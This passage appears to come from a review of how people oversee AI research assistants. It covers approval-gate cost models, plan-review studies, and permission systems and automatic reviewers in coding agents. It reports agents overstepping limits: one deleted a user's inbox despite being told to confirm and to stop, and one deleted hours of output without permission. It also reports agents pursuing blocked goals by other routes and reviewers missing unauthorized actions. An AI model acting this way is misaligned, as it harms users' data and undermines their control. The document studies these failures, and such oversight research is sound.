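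- The user spends *c* on every request, the cost of reading and answering it.
- The user stops a share *h* of the wrong actions, the catch rate, so an expected loss of (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*)*L* remains.
- The user blocks a share *f* of the right actions, the wrong-refusal rate. Each wrong refusal costs *R*, which adds *f* · *p* · *R*.

The gate pays when the total cost with it is lower than the expected loss without it:

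*c* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*)*L* + *f* · *p* · *R* < (1 − *p*)*L*

Subtracting the remaining loss from both sides gives a simpler rule:

***h*(1 − *p*)*L* > *c* + *f* · *p* · *R***

The left side is the expected loss that the gate prevents, and the right side is what the gate costs.

This example assumes that the assistant is right 99% of the time and the user never refuses a right action (*f* = 0). Each request costs $0.50, which is 30 seconds of work at $60 an hour. The table compares a careful reviewer, who catches 90% of wrong actions, with one who catches 13.6%. The section on approving individual actions covers measured catch rates.

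| Loss if wrong (*L*) | Catch rate (*h*) | Expected loss prevented | Cost of asking | Does the gate pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 0.9 | $18.00 | $0.50 | Yes |
| $2,000 | 0.136 | $2.72 | $0.50 | Yes |
| $50 | 0.9 | $0.45 | $0.50 | No |
| $50 | 0.136 | $0.07 | $0.50 | No |

Asking the careful reviewer is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than about $56, and asking the poor reviewer is worthwhile above about $368. Neither is worth asking when a mistake would cost $50. Both are at $2,000, although the poor reviewer still lets most of the wrong actions through.

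The rule includes every consideration that should decide the level of control. Higher stakes raise *L*. The ability to undo an action lowers it, because the only loss is then the time needed to reverse a mistake. A reliable check later in the work also lowers *L*. When work is easy to check, *c* is lower and *h* is higher. Expertise raises *h* and lowers *f*. A more reliable assistant raises *p*, which weakens the case for a gate, but not always by much. With a $2,000 loss and the careful reviewer, the gate remains worthwhile until the assistant makes fewer than one mistake in 3,600 actions.

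Wrong refusals can make a gate cost more than it saves. Suppose a mistake would cost $150, so the careful reviewer's gate prevents an expected loss of $1.35, well above the $0.50 cost of asking. If the reviewer also refuses 5% of right actions, and each of those refusals wastes $20 of work, the gate's cost rises to $1.49, which is more than the $1.35 it saves.

The rule treats each gate as independent, although each request can affect how carefully the user reads the next. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource and argues that sending too many requests can make a system less safe. Suppose a run contains 100 actions, each 99% likely to be right, and a mistake would cost $2,000 in five of them and $50 in the rest. Without gates, the expected loss is $147.50. Gates on the five expensive actions reduce it to $57.50 if the user catches 90% of the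 mistakes in those actions. If the user has to approve all 100 and the catch rate falls to 30%, the expected loss is $103.25. The 30% rate is an assumption, but the example shows why a gate that seems worthwhile by itself may not be worth adding to many others.

In research, *L* is the hardest number to estimate. A laboratory can put a price on a wasted day of computing, but not easily on a false finding that other scientists build on. The rule is still useful for comparing actions, since a user may know that one mistake would be far worse than another without putting a number on either. *Oversight Has a Capacity* also rejects the assumption that there is one correct answer about which actions are risky, so two users could reasonably put gates in different places.

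### A direct test of oversight strategies

The scales and the gate rule describe how control ought to work, but few experiments have compared whole strategies with real users. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four strategies with 48 participants, who supervised agents on live websites. The strategies differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and how closely they involved the person in it. The researchers measured how often the agents took problematic actions and whether participants intervened successfully, and asked participants about their experience.

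The choice of strategy had a more reliable effect on whether participants encountered problematic actions than on whether they could correct them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve participants' success at intervening as much once such an action became visible. In terms of the gate rule, planning seems to have raised *p*, the chance that an action is right, more than *h*, the chance that a person stops a wrong one. Agreeing on a plan is therefore unlikely to make a user much better at catching the remaining errors.

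Participants did not rate any of the four strategies best on every measure. The differences that depended on context were clearest in how much people trusted the agent. Interviews and comments suggested that people who had a control used it only if they recognized, while the agent was working, that a particular moment needed their judgment.

Chen and colleagues tested web tasks, where a problem may show up on the screen as a wrong page or an unwanted purchase. An error in a research assistant's work may give no such sign. The finding about recognition may therefore apply more strongly to research, but Chen and colleagues did not test that.

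## Agreeing the plan and redirecting the research between rounds

Many AI research assistants show the user a plan before they start. In plan review, the user reads, edits or rejects that plan, which can correct a misunderstanding before the assistant spends hours acting on it. But the user has to judge the plan before seeing any results. Some research systems therefore also return control between rounds of work, so that a scientist can change direction based on the latest findings.

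### From a draft plan to an accepted one

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe plan review in detail. Their system is an open-source prototype from Microsoft, with agents that browse the web, run code and handle files. If a user asks for a spreadsheet of the latest papers on a topic, it works like this:

1. A lead agent checks whether the request is clear and asks a question if it isn't.
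2. The lead agent drafts a plan in ordinary language and assigns each step to an agent. A web-browsing agent will find the papers, and a coding agent will put their titles, authors, dates, abstracts and links into a file.
3. The user edits the steps, describes a change in a message or asks for a new plan. The lead agent updates the plan and shows it again, as many times as the user wants.
4. The user accepts the plan, and the agents carry out the steps in order. If the plan stops working, the lead agent drafts another and asks for approval again.

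Mozannar and colleagues expected this to help mainly when the request is ambiguous or when the user has knowledge about how to do the task that the agent lacks. In their example, an agent asked to find a charger for a Surface laptop might reasonably plan to look on Amazon, while the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells it.

Deep research products have offered simpler ways for users to help shape the plan. OpenAI's tool asked clarifying questions before it started (Mozannar and colleagues, July 2025). Google's tool could write a new plan if the user asked for changes in a message (Feng, Pu and colleagues, *Cocoa*, 2024).

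An assistant asks only about what it recognizes as unclear, while a plan can also show choices that the assistant takes for granted, but only if its steps are more specific than the "clean it" in the clinic example. Short plans leave many of these choices out, and the median Magentic-UI plan had only two steps on three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues used.

Cocoa, a system for scientists that works inside a document editor, lets the user change the plan as the work proceeds. The agent proposes steps, and the researcher assigns each one to the agent or to themselves. The researcher can run one step, correct its output, and rewrite the steps that follow. For example, if the agent's literature search misses some relevant papers, the researcher can add them before the agent summarizes the collection. Feng, Pu and colleagues took the idea from computational notebooks, in which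 data scientists run and revise an analysis one block of code at a time. They argue that rigidly separating planning from execution leads to poor results, because plans often have to change once the first steps are done.

### What users do with a plan

People do use this kind of control. In the usage figures covered in the next section, users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests. It is harder to tell whether their changes improve the result.

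Mozannar and colleagues first tested Magentic-UI with simulated users, played by language models. They used 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions may require web browsing, reading files and running code. Without a user, the system answered 30.3% correctly. Accuracy rose to 42.6% with a simulated user that ran on a stronger model than the agents, and to 51.9% with one that had seen a human-written plan for each question.

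These gains cannot be credited to plan review alone, because the simulated user also helped when the agents got stuck and answered the question itself if they produced no answer. The user with the human-written plans answered 18% of the questions itself, which could account for up to 18 of the 21.6 percentage points gained. Mozannar and colleagues consider the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time, but this holds only if real users' changes usually help.

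They also watched 12 people use the system for an hour. Each person supervised three tasks at once, which were ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Participants often edited the plan before accepting it, usually to add a personal preference. One was "quite lenient on the plans" because they didn't clearly understand how the system worked. Four thought the system followed its plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it did not adopt their changes. Most also tried to change the plan during the run, with mixed success. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the plans helped.

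Cocoa was tested with researchers doing research tasks, so the evidence on it is more relevant here. In a laboratory study with 16 researchers, Feng, Pu and colleagues found that Cocoa made the agent easier to steer than a strong chat-based alternative did, without being harder to use. Seven researchers then used it in their own work for a week and valued being able to divide the steps explicitly between themselves and the agent. These findings concern the experience of steering and do not establish that the resulting research was better.

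### When editing makes a plan worse

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested directly whether editing plans helps. The analysis covers 248 online participants who supervised an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. About half of the participants could edit the agent's plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Independently of this, about half could correct each action as the agent carried out the plan.

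The researchers chose three tasks where the agent's plan was flawed and three where it was correct. They scored each final plan from 1 to 5, with 5 for a plan that covered every requirement and detail. The table includes only participants who could not correct individual actions, to isolate the effect of editing the plan.

| Task | Plan score, no editing | Plan score, with editing | Correct outcomes, no editing | Correct outcomes, with editing |
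|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency transactions | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Credit card repayment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% |
| Television repair booking | 3.0 | 2.7 | 44% | 36% |
| Changing an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3 | 95% | 75% |
| Return flight booking | 5.0 | 4.6 | 98% | 92% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 | 6% | 3% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6 | 54% | 47% |

On average, editing made the plans worse. Across all participants, it significantly lowered the plan score on four tasks and raised it on one. Editing had a statistically significant effect on outcomes for only two tasks. It improved them for the currency transactions and worsened them for the alarm.

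The average partly reflects the choice of tasks. Three of the plans already had the top score, so participants could only leave them alone or make them worse. An assistant that made more mistakes would give its users more to fix. But editing improved only one of the three flawed plans, the currency plan. Participants may have known what to look for in it, because the tutorial had taught them that each main step must contain a single action. The plan put two transactions into one step, which led the agent to carry out only one of them. Even so, most participants did not fix it.

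Participants' trust in a plan was calibrated about half the time whether or not they could edit it, although He et al. had expected editing to improve their judgment. Trust counted as calibrated if a participant trusted a plan with the top score or distrusted any other. Among participants who could not edit, 79% to 97% trusted any given flawed plan. The plans looked plausible, and editing them did not make people noticeably more skeptical. It did make the work more mentally demanding, rushed and frustrating.

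Correcting actions during execution helped when the plan was sound but the agent carried it out badly. The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent often picked an itinerary that did not match the request, which reviewing the plan could not have fixed. Letting people correct the agent's actions raised the share of correct outcomes from 6% to 23% among those who could not edit the plan.

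The experiment used GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than current assistants run on, and part of the plan score depended on following the required format. Participants were also handling invented errands, whereas a scientist reviewing a plan for their own data knows more and has more at stake. The results may still apply to users who know little about the method, such as the clinic's researcher, who may be unfamiliar with statistical tests.

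Planning looked better in Chen and colleagues' comparison of oversight strategies, described in the previous section, where agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based ones. The two results are compatible, because an agreed plan may keep an agent from doing things nobody asked for even if the user's edits don't make the plan more accurate.

A user should therefore add facts and preferences that the assistant lacks, but hesitate to rewrite a step without a definite reason. At the clinic, the researcher can tell the assistant that a blank record means a missed appointment. Replacing a statistical test because another sounds more familiar could easily make the analysis worse.

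### Choosing the next question between rounds

A plan agreed at the start can also become outdated when early results suggest a better question. Agent Laboratory, a system that takes a research idea through literature review, experiments and report writing, offers a simple way to control the work as it proceeds. In "co-pilot" mode, the system stops after each subtask so that a person can review the result (*Agent Laboratory*, 2025). The person either lets it continue or asks it to repeat the subtask with high-level notes, for example to include a paper that the literature review missed. In autonomous mode, the person supplies only the initial idea.

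*AgentRxiv* (2025), a follow-up project, reports that co-pilot mode can improve research quality, although all its own experiments used autonomous mode. Comparing the two modes is difficult because each time the reviewer sends work back, the agents get another attempt as well as the reviewer's notes, and the extra attempt might have helped by itself.

Co-pilot mode mostly lets a person ask for improvements to work already under way, whereas DiscoveryAgent, built by Queen and colleagues, lets the scientist change the question. It divides an investigation into rounds that each test one hypothesis. At the end of a round, the system saves its report, code and accumulated findings, then stops. An agent then proposes several hypotheses for the next round, each with a justification and a plan for testing it.

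The scientist can accept one of these hypotheses, edit it, ask for a revision or write a different one. Before choosing, they can ask an audit agent about what happened in earlier rounds. They can also add general guidance, such as to avoid causal language. The system then runs the round without further approval, and its instructions limit it to analyses related to the chosen hypothesis.

Agreeing the plan and redirecting the research between rounds requires few decisions for the amount of work done. In an economics study, DiscoveryAgent made 160 requests to its specialized agents over seven rounds, and an economist chose the hypothesis for the last six rounds. An approval gate on every request would have interrupted the economist 160 times. The astronomer who used the system felt that working this way reduced approval fatigue.

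The drawback is that an error inside a round can pass unnoticed into the next one. In a genetics study, DiscoveryAgent had to identify families of related genes. It grouped them by the first letters of their names, which put every gene beginning with "CD" into one family and undermined that round's conclusion. A computational biologist was choosing the hypotheses, but the mistake was found only in an audit after the run.

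### Steered and autonomous runs compared

Queen and colleagues compared steered and autonomous runs of DiscoveryAgent on one task, predicting how changes to a protein's building blocks affect its function. A machine-learning scientist with experience in protein modeling steered one run, and the system chose its own hypotheses in the other. The data came from 217 laboratory experiments (assays). For each one, the researchers measured how closely the predicted ranking of the changes matched the real one, using Spearman's correlation, which equals 1 for a perfect match.

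| | Steered run | Autonomous run |
|---|---|---|
| Median correlation | 0.551 | 0.531 |
| Rank among 113 methods | 2nd | 3rd |
| Assays on which it did better | 134 | 83 or fewer |
| Model that wrote and ran the code | Opus 4.6 for eight rounds, then Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |

The scientist steered the system toward learning the effects of mutations directly from the laboratory data. Without steering, the system combined scores from existing models. The predictor from the steered run was better on average across the assays (*p* = 0.0006).

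That test compares two finished predictors on many proteins. It does not show that steering would help again, because there was only one run of each kind and one scientist. The steered run also used a stronger model for most of its coding, which might explain the whole gap. When the researchers ran an ordinary coding agent on the same task, it scored 0.530 with Opus 4.6 and 0.505 with Sonnet 4.6. That difference of 0.025 was not statistically significant, but it is larger than the 0.020 difference between the steered and autonomous runs. Queen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot credit the advantage to steering alone, because the runs differed in models and budgets.

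DiscoveryAgent also did well without steering when it had a clear target. In the variable-star comparison described earlier, it chose its own hypotheses and reached 86.23% balanced accuracy, the highest of the systems tested. A model built on expert-designed features reached 83.56%. DiscoveryAgent's lead over Kosmos was too small to be statistically reliable.

In the three open-ended studies, the experts contributed in ways that a score would not capture. The astronomer repeatedly had to decide whether the aim was to identify nearby galaxies or to estimate every galaxy's distance. The economist kept steering the system away from causal claims that a descriptive analysis could not support. The biologist found that the system's hypotheses often needed substantial editing to pose a meaningful question.

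These accounts give good reason to think expert guidance was useful, but none of the three studies had an autonomous run for comparison. It can also be hard to say whose idea a successful hypothesis was. The main genetics finding concerned "relay genes", which many genes regulate and which influence many others. Queen and colleagues credit DiscoveryAgent with proposing this hypothesis in the sixth round, but by then the biologist had shaped the earlier rounds and was choosing what to test.

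### Do people choose research directions better?

Queen and colleagues give scientists control over hypotheses partly because earlier research found that language models' ideas seemed novel at first but were less feasible, and lost their novelty once somebody carried them out. Two newer studies test related abilities and appear to disagree.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well people and AI models choose experiments in AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a method they call shadow evaluation, in which they gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper and asked its authors to grade the result.

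| | TasteVal | Shadow evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A fixed problem with a numerical score | An open research question |
| Amount of evidence | Eight tasks, six runs per model on each | Two papers, one main run on each |
| Feedback during the work | A score for each submission | Reviews from AI tools |
| Standard for comparison | The best human attempt under the same budget | A paper worthy of a leading conference |
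| Final judge | A hidden test | The original authors |

In TasteVal, the person or model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding agent did the programming for everyone, which kept programming skill out of the comparison. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one advanced AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each task.

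Efficiency was measured by how much computing the expert and the model each needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing and the model 20, the model was twice as efficient. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost about $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's attempt. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone hardly changed the result.

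This is strong evidence against having a person choose each experiment when the problem is fixed and a reliable score is available. Jaffe and Sherburn explicitly leave out the choice of problem. They also did not test a scientist steering an agent, because the experts had to design experiments and interpret results without AI assistance. A scientist using DiscoveryAgent, by contrast, can accept the agent's proposal when it is better than their own.

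Most research questions do not come with a score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore repeated four tasks without telling the models how they would be scored or showing them any scores. Opus 5.0, an earlier model, went from 1.12 times as efficient as the experts to 0.54 times. The efficiency of Opus 4.5, a still older model, fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts always had the score, so the test does not show whether people would have coped better without it.

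People did not stand out for originality either. Jaffe and Sherburn found no major component that was new to the literature in the 540 submissions from models or in the experts' submissions, 72% of which combined existing methods. The experts' clearest advantage was in judging whether a result was meaningful. The best of them began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models in the test, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

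In a shadow evaluation, Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing for experiments. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model had changed. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

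The agents' mistake was to abandon their first hypotheses after small, weak tests. Both sets of authors recognized these hypotheses as similar to the ones they had started with themselves. On the data question, the agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then argued that no such detector could exist, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap".

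Reviewing the agents' plans at the start would probably not have prevented this. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers later criticized many of the same weaknesses as the human authors and never recommended acceptance in the agents' own review process. The agents had the criticism they needed to change direction, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. Control between rounds lets a scientist decide whether to change direction.

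Nobody redirected the agents during the runs, so Kirgis and colleagues did not test whether a scientist would have rescued the projects. They also did not give another researcher the same six days. The original authors had spent months on their questions, knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of Kirgis's team disclose that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. A repeat of the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, but the study still covers only two research questions.

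Opus 5.5 is newer than the model in the shadow evaluation, but that does not fully explain why the results disagree. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Opus 4.8, which was 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts, with a confidence interval that included 1. A model roughly as good as an expert at choosing experiments for a fixed problem therefore still failed to produce an acceptable answer to an open question. The two studies set different standards, so they cannot show how large this gap is, but they suggest that skill at improving a score is a poor guide to whether an agent can tell when a research direction has failed or deserves a better test.

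The case for human direction is therefore strongest when someone has to choose the question, decide what would count as an answer, or judge whether to give up. Between those decisions, a scientist who insists on choosing every experiment may slow down an agent that chooses better. This division is an inference from two separate studies, neither of which compared steered and unsteered agents on the same open question. A fair test would give steered and unsteered agents the same models and budget, repeat the runs with several scientists, and have reviewers grade the results without knowing which agents were steered.

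Until then, a scientist deciding what to do next should look at the hypotheses the agent has dropped as well as the ones it recommends. For each dropped hypothesis, they can check how much data the agent used to rule it out and whether the result was larger than the variation between repeated runs.

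## Asking for approval before individual actions

Even after the user agrees to a plan, the assistant still chooses many smaller actions, such as running a command, deleting a temporary file or sending results to a colleague. An approval gate makes it wait for the user's permission before taking some of these actions. Evidence from coding agents suggests that people approve nearly every request, including most of the dangerous ones.

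### From a proposed action to an answer

Suppose the clinic's assistant has finished its analysis and is about to email it to the managers. The language model writes a tool call containing the recipient, the message and the attachment. Before executing the call, the software around the model compares it with the user's settings. According to Anthropic's documentation, its agent software first checks deny rules, which block any action that matches them. It then checks the permission mode, a general setting for the session, which may approve the action at once. Next it checks allow rules, which approve the actions they match. If none of these blocks or approves the action, the software asks the user.

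These checks work even if the model ignores its instructions. Anthropic says that a prompt affects what Claude tries to do but not what Claude Code allows. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", with no software enforcing the instruction. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

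Approval requests often give users little information about the action. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed the approval designs of products in use and found that most requests show only the raw command on a single line. Some ask "Allow this action?" with no context. The clinic's researcher might see the managers' address and a file name, but not whether the file contains individual patients' records.

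When Codex requests approval, the user can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. With the second option, similar actions go ahead without further requests.

When a user refuses an action, the agent may look for another way to reach the same goal. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer describes refusing several of an agent's requests. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the developer could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues therefore want products to let users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. For example, a user could tell an agent not to attempt anything that requires a password, as well as refuse to let it read the password file.

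### Settings that reduce the number of requests

Answering every approval request soon becomes tedious, so products offer several ways to avoid it. The table describes the main ones, using Claude Code's behavior where products differ.

| Setting | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Manual mode | The user answers every request that no rule has settled | Attention declines as requests accumulate |
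| Allow-list | Actions that match a rule run without a request | A broad rule can cover almost anything |
| "Don't ask again" | One yes also covers later actions of the same type | The user has not seen the later actions |
| Deny rule | The software blocks matching actions in every mode | The user has to foresee the danger |
| Automatic reviewer | A model allows or blocks each action it checks | The user may never see the actions it wrongly allows |
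| Bypass mode | Everything runs unless a deny rule blocks it | Nobody checks the remaining actions |

Many users choose the more permissive settings. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. It also reports that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs and manage files. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own allow rule for such commands.

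Many of these rules let the agent run any Python script, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to letting it run any command. An assistant may do a whole data analysis in Python, so one such rule can eliminate every approval request during the analysis.

When an agent acts without approval, researchers can lose hours of computation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects users' reports of agents damaging files. In one report, Claude deleted 11 hours of a model's output without permission and restarted the job while the user was asleep.

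### A model that answers instead of the user

An automatic reviewer is meant to avoid both constant approval requests and unchecked actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design of Anthropic's version, called auto mode. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without review. So do edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can inspect them later in the record of changes. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewer.

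The reviewer works in two stages. A fast, cautious filter first flags actions that might need blocking. The model then reasons about each flagged action before deciding whether to block it. In an early test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of acceptable actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%.

The reviewer can read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This keeps the agent from persuading the reviewer to approve an action, and keeps hostile instructions in a web page from reaching the reviewer. But the reviewer may lack a fact it needs. If an agent tries to cancel a computing job whose number the user never mentioned, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

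When the reviewer blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason and an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve actions. If the agent is running without a user interface, as it might overnight, the software ends the run instead.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. On October 22, it announced that most Claude apps would get the same default on those plans the following week. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode on every plan.

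In OpenAI's Codex, the agent acts freely inside a sandbox, and a second agent reviews its requests to act outside it. OpenAI uses a separate reviewer because an agent trained to finish the task may treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. OpenAI reports that sessions with this reviewer stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions in manual mode.

These reviewers mainly look for damage and unauthorized actions. Anthropic's original rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, using untrusted code or services, and interfering with shared systems, but not whether an analysis is sound. The reviewers can still protect research. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent tried to stop processes on about 2,000 computing units and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. The reviewer flagged the commands before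 they ran.

### What people and the automatic reviewer caught

Before changing the default, Anthropic tested whether its reviewer was at least as safe as an ordinary user. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment prepared for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run either way.

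The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused six that the reviewer allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
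| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the reviewer did alone. This would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers helped so little partly because they tended to miss the same commands as the reviewer, and a second check is most useful when it catches mistakes the first one missed. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only 5.2% of those it allowed. If their refusals had been unrelated to the reviewer's decisions, they would have refused about 16 of the commands it allowed.

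The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the reviewer's catch rate stayed the same. This fits approval fatigue, though Anthropic does not say whether it assigned the timing at random. Part of the drop may also come from a change in who was still being tested, since testers who click quickly may get through more requests.

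The pattern is similar in everyday use, where Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests, a much higher share than for plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve reflexively, but acknowledges that most requests are probably safe. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, since a careful reviewer would also approve most safe requests. For comparison, OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves around 99% of what it reviews. The stronger evidence is that testers approved commands they should have refused.

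### Limits of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the study, although the vendor recorded the answers. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something, so they may have been less careful than real users. Knowing that someone was evaluating them could instead have made them more careful.

The commands were also clearly dangerous, the kind the reviewer was built to stop, so the result provides little evidence about actions that are wrong only because of something the user knows. Anthropic reports catch rates for the study but not how many acceptable requests the testers or the reviewer refused.

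The study also does not show what careful people can do. In its earlier article, Anthropic said that switching to the reviewer was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. At that time, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. Anthropic has since changed the default, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

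Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

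Those percentages depend on which sessions were flagged. For example, two equally safe modes could each have 100,000 sessions, 63 of them with serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Users also chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiment.

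In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's article, the developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that automatic review is better than constant requests for approval. But he notes that the reviewer let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He is more worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on this.

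In those tests, run by the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, so the models resisted almost all attacks without the reviewer's help. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

### Ambiguous requests and unreviewed edits

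An independent test of an early version of auto mode found a far lower catch rate. Ji, Li and colleagues (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026) built a benchmark called AmPermBench from 128 requests to clean up files, cancel computing jobs or do similar maintenance. For each request, they defined exactly which items the user had authorized the agent to change. They then judged 253 actions the agent attempted.

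| | Unauthorized actions | Allowed by mistake | Authorized actions | Blocked by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the reviewer checked | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| File edits it did not check | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All actions | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The 81% miss rate is compatible with Anthropic's figures because the two tests measured different things. Anthropic's testers and reviewer judged commands that were recognizably dangerous from their text alone. AmPermBench deliberately made the right and wrong targets similar. For example, a user might ask the agent to cancel an old job when a colleague has a job with nearly the same name. The command to cancel either one looks ordinary, and the reviewer cannot see the tool output that might show who owns the job.

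The early reviewer did worst when the request named a single target, missing 94.4% of unauthorized actions, compared with 77.6% when the request covered a wide range of targets. Ji and colleagues suggest that the reviewer was more likely to flag large operations but did not check whether the user had authorized each target. They caution that the mix of tasks explains part of the difference between the two rates.

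Unreviewed file edits also raised the miss rate. When the agent could not find the usual command for a task, it often changed the file that recorded the state of the system. Auto mode allowed these edits because the file was inside the project folder. The agent edited the file because that was the easiest way to do what the user had asked, not to evade review.

The test covered only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with one run per request in a simulated environment. Another Claude model judged the actions, and it agreed with a person on 44 of the 50 that Ji and colleagues checked. They ran the test in April 2026, soon after Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview. Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information about the environment it protects. Ji and colleagues also did not ask people to judge the same actions, so their results do not show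 that a human reviewer would have caught more.

The lack of approval requests for file edits is still a reason for caution in research. Programmers usually keep a complete history of their code, so they can inspect and undo an edit, but a folder of spreadsheets may have no such history. If an assistant overwrites a column of measurements, no request appears and the original values may be lost. Making the raw data read-only, as the clinic's researcher did, prevents this without relying on a reviewer.

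### Rules that users write themselves

If people tire of approval requests and reviewers don't know what the user wants, users could decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan tested this with 113 people who did not work in software, so the results are more relevant to many researchers than studies of programmers. They supervised a simulated assistant as it handled a day of email, travel and similar errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

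The first group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participant. Before the day began, the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| | Approved every action | Automatic review | Own rules |
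|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching requests that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who set their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, their rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than the automatic review group's, but that difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

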